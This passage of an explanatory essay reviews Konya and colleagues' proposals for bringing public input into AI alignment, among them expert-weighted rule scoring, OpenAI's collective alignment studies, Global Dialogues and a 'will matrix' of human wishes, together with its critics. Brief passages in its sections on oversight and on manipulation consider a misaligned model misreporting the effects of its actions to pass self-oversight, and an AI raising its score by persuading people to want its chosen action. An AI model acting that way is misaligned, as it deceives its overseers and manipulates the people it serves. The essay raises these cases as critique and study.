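where $\Delta p_h(f\mid a)$ is how much she expects the answer to change the probability of that future. A vote on answers or rules mixes the two factors. Konya and colleagues wanted the public to supply the first and experts to supply the second. Since nobody can rate every possible future, the public votes on a short list of objectives instead.

They tried this on mental health, with separate objectives for general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans wrote more than 1,000 statements. GPT-4 turned those with a max-min agreement above roughly 50% into draft objectives, seven mental health experts revised the drafts, and about 300 more people voted on them. An objective stayed only if more than 75% of voters supported it overall and more than 66% did in every group. Some objectives are outcomes to bring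 about ("The user avoids impulsive actions"), some are outcomes to prevent, such as harmful stereotypes about mental health, and the rest are values such as compassion. The three complete sets had 96–98% support, with at least 92% in every group.

The experts then worked with GPT-4 to write 9 to 27 rules for each kind of situation. For instance, to help users avoid impulsive actions, the AI should not volunteer advice like "You should just break up with your partner." The experts also judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expect it to help minus the share who expect it to hurt, averaged over the objectives.

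To score a chatbot's answer, another language model, GPT-4o, grades it on each applicable rule $r$ from 1 (follows) to −1 (breaks). With $s_r$ for the grade and $w_r$ for the rule's weight, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Suppose two rules apply, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. An answer that follows the first completely and partly breaks the second gets grades of 1 and −0.5. Its score is (0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.625. With equal weights, the score would be 0.25.

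Mental health experts rated 65 answers by how well they served the objectives. The automatic scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.841, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.75 and 0.90. The weights mattered very little, since counting all rules equally gave 0.833.

Support for the objectives was nearly unanimous, while an earlier mental health policy from the 2023 process had only 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that the separation explains the difference, because people who don't have to predict consequences can't disagree over their predictions. This is plausible, but objectives are also easier to agree on because they leave hard choices open. Hardly anyone opposes compassion, but two objectives can conflict, for instance when reassuring a user would confirm a mistaken idea about their illness. Participants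 did rank the objectives, but the formula counts them all equally, so the ranking has no effect on the score. In practice, the experts settle such conflicts when they choose the rules. The study leaves the conflicting parts of public opinion to future research.

In OpenAI's recorded talk *Collective Alignment* (2024), Teddy Lee, a product manager at the company, described a mental health process of the same design. He asked whether a chatbot should send a user with a mental health problem to a human professional or keep talking, a good example of a choice that experts shouldn't make alone. One of the public's objectives for high-risk situations is that the user takes "appropriate positive action", which doesn't answer his question.

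The correlation is partly circular because mental health experts helped to write the rules, set the weights and rated the 65 answers, and the study describes no separate panel for the ratings. The result shows that GPT-4o can apply the experts' rules and reach roughly the experts' conclusions. It does not show whether the answers would help users, which experts can also mispredict. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of rated answers limits their work and that GPT-4o may not grade as an expert would. They also hope that AI can eventually do some of the experts' work. In their test, GPT-4 judged the effects of rules about as well as one expert, but not as well as several experts combined.

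The study also did not change any model. It suggests that developers could use the scores to train models, block bad answers or check a model before release, but it tested none of these uses. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had already trained a model on public input. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) collected principles from about 1,000 Americans on Polis and trained a model to follow them. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed its tasks equally well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the majority's principles then govern the model even for users who reject them. The same would be true of Konya's rules, because requiring support in every group protects only the groups that the organizers chose to count. They did not count the people who opposed all restrictions in 2023 as a group.

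### Public input at the laboratories since 2024

As far as the public record shows, Konya's projects influenced OpenAI's research but not its rules. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team that would run pilots to bring the grant projects' prototypes into its models, and in April Lee said that this work was under way. OpenAI's later reports on public input don't mention adopting any of the three policies or the mental health rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

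The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each sensitive prompt and explained their choices. A model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

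Alice's problem applies here too because these participants judged answers, although their written reasons may help to separate wishes from predictions. OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation that it never asked them whether the final proposals reflected their views. The 2023 process did put its finished policies to 1,000 people. OpenAI defends its internal review by arguing that participants judged single conversations and couldn't weigh wider risks, such as mass political manipulation.

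Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used data from the same OpenAI study to build a scoring system much like the one in *Chain of Alignment*, except that the criteria came from the public. They also tested it more strictly, in a follow-up where 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked fresh answers. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%, and the scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75%. These figures aren't directly comparable with a correlation of 0.841, and disagreement among individuals limits how accurate any single score can be. But they give a more realistic idea of how well criteria predict the judgments of people who didn't write them.

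Another weakness of ranking ready-made answers is that people can't choose an answer they aren't shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta researchers Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression and matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers from a model included one with traditional values just 15% of the time. OpenAI had tried to prevent this problem by generating answers from different points of view. The problem is smaller on Remesh because participants write the answers themselves.

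Remesh's main role in this field is now in Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations on AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, says in *Global Dialogues* that it built the series with Remesh and Prolific. AI companies can submit questions or become "committed audiences", which promise to consider the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the nonprofit's earlier assemblies. The nonprofit's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports six dialogues with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) count only about 7,500 participants in seven dialogues.

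They also measured how closely the participants resembled the world's population. If $p_i$ is a group's share of the sample and $q_i$ its share of the world, their index is

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

and a perfect match gives 1. The dialogues averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. A sample of 1,000 can't fill all 2,699 of those combinations, and even an ideal one would reach only 0.79, so the dialogues achieved a little over 40% of what was possible. The index also covers only demographics. A sample could match the world on all of them and still contain too many AI enthusiasts, as the American samples did in 2023.

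The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations of AI models. It doesn't name any decision they changed.

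## Konya's case for a public record of what humanity wants

In Konya's view, peace envoys and AI developers share the problem that their decisions affect many people who want different things. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya and colleagues propose that both work from one public, constantly updated record of what people want.

Konya and colleagues start from a moral belief that humanity should keep and expand its power to choose its own future. They don't try to prove it, and they tell readers who would rather hand the future to a superior AI that the paper is probably not for them. They then argue that governments, companies and other large institutions direct much of the energy and money that shape the future, and that AI systems may come to direct more. Each of these systems works toward some futures and not others. If a single set of aims guided all of them, choosing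 those aims would amount to choosing humanity's future, so humanity should choose them. They conclude that powerful systems should follow the will of humanity, and that a system that affects only some people, such as a local government, should follow the will of those people.

The conclusion goes further than the premises require. People can choose their future by voting, arguing, striking and replacing governments, without a system that measures their wishes and acts on them. A machine that gave everyone what they wanted might leave them with less control. The belief in human agency supports public control over powerful systems, and a record of wishes is only one way to achieve that control.

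"Will" has a narrow meaning here. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes described it as the last appetite before an action. Konya and colleagues similarly define a person's will as the judgments about possible futures that remain after deliberation and determine what the person voluntarily does. Someone who scrolls mindlessly through a social media feed reveals preferences but not will. They use the term deliberative alignment for steering institutions or AI by people's will with tools such as Remesh. (OpenAI later gave the same name to an unrelated training method.)

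Konya and his coauthors think one method can serve both the UN and AI because both have to find out what people want, list possible actions, predict the effects of each, judge how well those effects match what people want, and carry out the best action. A parliament does this through elections, draft laws, commissioned studies and debate. Chatbot training does it through human ratings of answers, which combine the predictions and judgments in one score. But an AI agent might take millions of actions a minute, so it needs opinions on far more subjects than a legislature, which passes a few laws at a time. A legislature mostly needs to know where people agree, while an AI agent also needs to know where they disagree, which helps it find the limits of what they will accept.

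Konya and colleagues divide the program into three "mandates for action". The first is to create a record that nearly everyone trusts and anyone can use for free. The second is to build deliberative technology into how powerful institutions make decisions. The third is to make sure the most powerful AI systems follow the will of humanity.

They want the record to be a public good because collecting opinions is expensive, and even powerful institutions make do with crude substitutes. A shared record would spare each institution that expense, and inference should work better on one large table than on many small ones. An international organization would run it, with local teams to reach people who have no internet access. A permanent endowment would pay for the organization, to keep funders from bending it to their own interests. The organization would publish the raw votes and the inference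 model so that outsiders could check them.

Publishing the votes could endanger the people who cast them. The plan blurs each participant's location, but Konya and colleagues expect that no two people will have exactly the same opinions. A long record of someone's votes could therefore identify them, which is a serious risk in the countries where the UN has used Remesh.

They suggest spending $10 billion to $100 billion a year on the three mandates. This estimate relies on a rule of thumb that firms spend $1 on market research for every $50 they spend carrying out a decision. It also relies on guesses about how much of the world's energy use already serves what people want, such as 60% in liberal democracies.

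### The will matrix

The record would be a table, called the will matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future. A statement could be a wish, a moral principle or even a video of a planned city. The number in each cell, $w_{ij}$, would measure how well statement $j$ fits the will of person $i$.

People could not fill in such a table by hand. If each of 8 billion people contributed one statement, it would have 64 billion billion cells. A person who voted every ten seconds for a year, without sleeping, would cast about 3.2 million votes, enough to fill 0.04% of one row. Even if everyone voted at this rate, finishing the table would take more than 30 lifetimes.

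Konya and colleagues plan to infer the rest, relying on their claim that the number of votes needed per person stays constant as the table grows. This works only if opinions follow relatively few patterns. If $r$ patterns explain everyone's opinions, about $2rN$ numbers determine a table with $N$ people and $N$ statements, so each person must cast at least $2r$ votes. Ten patterns would require at least 20 votes per person, and a thousand would require at least 2,000, which would take about five and a half hours at ten seconds per vote. The real requirement would be higher because a yes-or-no vote carries less information than a number.

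This calculation depends on the number of patterns, not the size of humanity, so the 0.04% is less discouraging than it looks. Nobody knows the number of patterns, and Konya and colleagues say only that it may grow much more slowly than the table. In a Remesh dialogue, all the answers in a round respond to one question, which keeps the number down. But the will matrix is supposed to cover everything, including matters that concern only one or two people, such as the paper's examples "Alice marries Bob" and "Alice feels no back pain". Strangers' votes on other subjects are almost no help in predicting whether Bob wants to marry Alice. Inference is more plausible for public matters such as taxes or energy, where people's views are more closely related.

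### How an AI would use the record

An AI system would first generate several possible actions. A language model would predict the effects of each one and rate, from −1 to 1, how well those effects fulfill each statement in the record. The system would weight the ratings by public support, add them up and choose the action with the highest total. If $W_j$ is the average of $w_{ij}$ over all people, and $e_j(a)$ is the rating of action $a$ on statement $j$, then

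$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_j W_j\,e_j(a)$$

Suppose an AI controls a dam above a village of seven farmers and three fishers. The record contains two statements, "The fields get enough water" and "The river is full of fish." The farmers fully support the first, the fishers fully support the second, and neither group cares about the other's statement. Average support is therefore 0.7 for the first statement and 0.3 for the second.

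| Action | Effect on fields | Effect on fish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send most of the water to the fields | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| Split the water | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.37 |

The AI sends most of the water to the fields.

This design is attractive mainly because people judge outcomes instead of actions. A wish for a river full of fish applies to any action whose effect on fish the AI can predict, even one that people wouldn't understand, whereas a rating of a chatbot's answer helps only with similar answers. Konya and colleagues tried the calculation with OpenAI's models on a few chatbot answers and a few statements. The trial showed that a computer can produce the scores, but the researchers had no human judgments to compare them with.

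A written constitution is a simpler way to bring public values into AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* favors constitutions over ratings by hired workers because the public can read and debate a list of principles. Konya and colleagues had already pointed out in *Chain of Alignment* that when a constitution's principle is vague, such as choosing the answer with "the most good qualities", applying it is itself a value judgment, so the model takes over some of the public's power. This criticism of vague principles is fair, but people can at least read a constitution, unlike a record with billions of statements.

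### Better oversight, taxes and licenses

Konya and colleagues also suggest that AI could improve its own oversight. Better models already help loosely. Within months of GPT-4's release, Remesh was using it to write questions and summarize results. They propose going further by having the same model choose the actions, predict their effects, extend the record and calculate the scores. Training the model on these tasks should make it more capable, and a more capable model should do them better, so oversight would keep up with the AI. They call this "rational conjecture" and say it needs experiments.

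The approach is vulnerable because a model can predict effects well and still misreport them. A misaligned model could describe a harmful action as harmless, and the better it understood the scoring, the more convincing its description would be. Even an aligned model will tend to overlook its own errors when it checks its work. Independent models or human experts would have to check the predictions, which weakens the claim that oversight improves automatically.

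To give companies a reason to take part, Konya and colleagues propose a tax $T=R\times M$, where $R$ is the revenue from an AI system and $M$ is its measured misalignment, from 0 to 1. A system with revenue of $10 billion and a misalignment of 0.2 would owe $2 billion. Their alternative is a license that developers could get and keep only while their system stayed above a required level of alignment. Penalties could include prison. They warn that licensing could favor large companies over startups, and that neither measure would control state projects or collective open-source ones. They therefore also suggest building a well-aligned system that wins the race to advanced AI, and holding a worldwide deliberation to produce rules that every country in the race might adopt.

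Both the tax and the license would depend on a reliable measure, which does not yet exist. In the example, lowering $M$ from 0.2 to 0.1 would save the company $1 billion a year, even if the score improved and the system did not. Revenue is also a poor measure of harm, since a developer who gave away a dangerous model would owe no tax on it.

### Objections and replies

Konya and colleagues take no position on how to combine conflicting wishes, and they admit that some readers will find this unsatisfactory. In the village, averaging favors sending most of the water to the fields. Max-min agreement, applied to the scores, favors splitting it, because the fishers' score is −0.6 under the first plan and 0.3 under the second. Ordinary voting rules also conflict. Revel and Pénigaud imagine seven voters. Four rank the candidates a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. Candidate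 a has the most first places, but b wins by nine points to eight if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one.

Konya's side answers that a precisely defined table at least makes the question easier to work on. Institutions could also apply several rules and look for actions that do well under all of them. But an AI that acts continuously needs another rule for cases where those rules favor different actions, and whoever chose that rule would have much of the power that the record was supposed to give the public.

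Adding up scores across statements gives extra weight to wishes that are submitted more than once. Konya and colleagues note that existing work on voting doesn't directly cover this problem. If the fishers also submit "Fish are plentiful in the river", their wish counts twice. Sending the water to the fields then scores 0.27 and splitting it scores 0.46, so the decision changes even though nobody's wishes have changed. The record would need a reliable way to merge duplicates, and people will disagree about which statements mean the same thing.

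Minorities have particular reason to fear averaging. Konya and colleagues want the definition to include every part of a person's will, so a majority's wish to expel a minority would enter the record like any other wish. A rule that requires support in every group could block it, but someone must decide which groups count. The formula also contains no rights that hold regardless of the votes. A developer could add such rights, as democracies do in their constitutions, but the record would then no longer be the only guide.

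Polis, Community Notes and Remesh represent opinion as a table of people and statements, an approach Revel and Pénigaud call the "will matrix hypothesis". They question whether there is a collective will to record, because in their view none exists apart from the procedure that measures it. For example, secret ballots protect voters from pressure, while public ballots make them answerable to others. The two can give different results, and Revel and Pénigaud hold that neither is the true one.

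This criticism only partly applies to Konya's proposal. He and his co-authors define will as the result of deliberation, expect it to keep changing, and call their definition an approximation at best, so they don't need people to have a fixed will beforehand. They do need people to have finished deliberating when they vote, and a vote cast in ten seconds is weak evidence of that. Ovadya considers deeper deliberation, with experts and teaching materials, crucial for important decisions. He co-wrote *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* but added a statement in which he worried that the phrase "will of humanity" suggests a single set of goals, that readers might treat poll results as sufficient, and that talk of winning an AI race could do harm.

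The larger disagreement is over whether the results should bind anyone. Revel and Pénigaud would use them only to guide public debate. They argue that citizens can understand how a majority vote works but not how a model infers their opinions, and that nobody can hold a model responsible for a decision. They also fear that anyone who claims to know exactly what the people want could use the claim to silence opponents.

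Konya's plan for institutions partly addresses these concerns. He and his co-authors sketch an ideal government for a colony on Mars, in which citizens vote directly on laws. Officials consult the record when they have to act quickly, and the citizens' legislature can remove those officials. The plan for AI has no comparable step, because the system carries out the action with the highest score. The critics would instead have a language model summarize people's considered opinions, possibly without a table, but they acknowledge that this would be harder to interpret.

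A record with this much influence would also attract manipulation. Konya and colleagues propose to verify that participants are real people, detect coordinated voting and let outsiders check the data. These measures can catch fake votes, but not sincere votes from people who have been misled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. Humanity's goals emerge from billions of conversations, and AI now mediates many of them, so the goals can drift from what people would otherwise have chosen.

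The scoring method could make this worse. In the basic version, the AI compares future outcomes with what people want now, so changing their minds wouldn't raise its score. Konya and colleagues also offer a more flexible version that gives weight to what people will want later. An AI using that version could raise its score by persuading people to want whatever it was about to do. The researchers list the corruption of human will as an open problem.

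Finally, the AI may predict effects wrongly. If sending the water to the fields would really affect the fish by −0.9 instead of −0.6, its score falls to 0.36 and splitting the water becomes the better choice. *Chain of Alignment* leaves the predictions to experts. This can reduce errors, but it also gives the predictor power to interpret people's wishes. Konya and colleagues describe a person who opposes nuclear reactors only because they believe reactors cause cancer, and whose deeper wish is that people not die slow, painful deaths. A system that follows the deeper wish might build the reactors. This would be reasonable if the person has the facts wrong and has no other objection, but the system could be mistaken about either.

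### Konya's own tests

Konya and colleagues say that a vote reveals will only if it is voluntary and deliberate and affects the future in a way both sides understand. They show that these conditions can be met in a simple case with two actions and two statements. If an AI uses the record, a vote for one statement raises the score of the action that fulfills it, so the voter is right to think the vote makes that future more likely. The proof holds only if at least one system uses the votes.

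Paid survey panels may not pass this test. For *Chain of Alignment*, Konya and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and told them that their votes would have an important impact, but the study changed no chatbot. Even if the votes were sincere, they may have been closer to survey answers than to acts of will. Konya and colleagues concede that public support is an imperfect measure of will, and suggest measuring how much time people would give to an objective after longer deliberation. Payment also brings in more participants without necessarily making them more honest or thoughtful, as the 2023 paper notes. That paper offers the Libyan dialogues as a case that passes the test, but the evidence that they affected the negotiations is thin.

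Konya and colleagues warn that for-profit companies and governments could misrepresent the will of humanity, by accident or out of self-interest, if they controlled verification. This is a particular problem for Remesh, a company whose staff and their co-authors produced the accuracy figures for its inference. The planned independent organization with open data would address this, but the existing consultations don't have that protection.

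Konya's later work addresses smaller parts of the program. *Chain of Alignment* replaced the endless list of statements with a short list of objectives. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, he and his co-authors say they put workable solutions ahead of ideal ones, and the index he published with Hadfield in 2026 could help check whether a global record is representative. He also co-wrote a broader review of online deliberation, *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, with Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024). It describes collective dialogues as usually one part of a larger decision process that often includes in-person meetings. The review also finds that they are too often one-off experiments because institutions lack the money, staff or political will to continue, all of which a permanent record would need.
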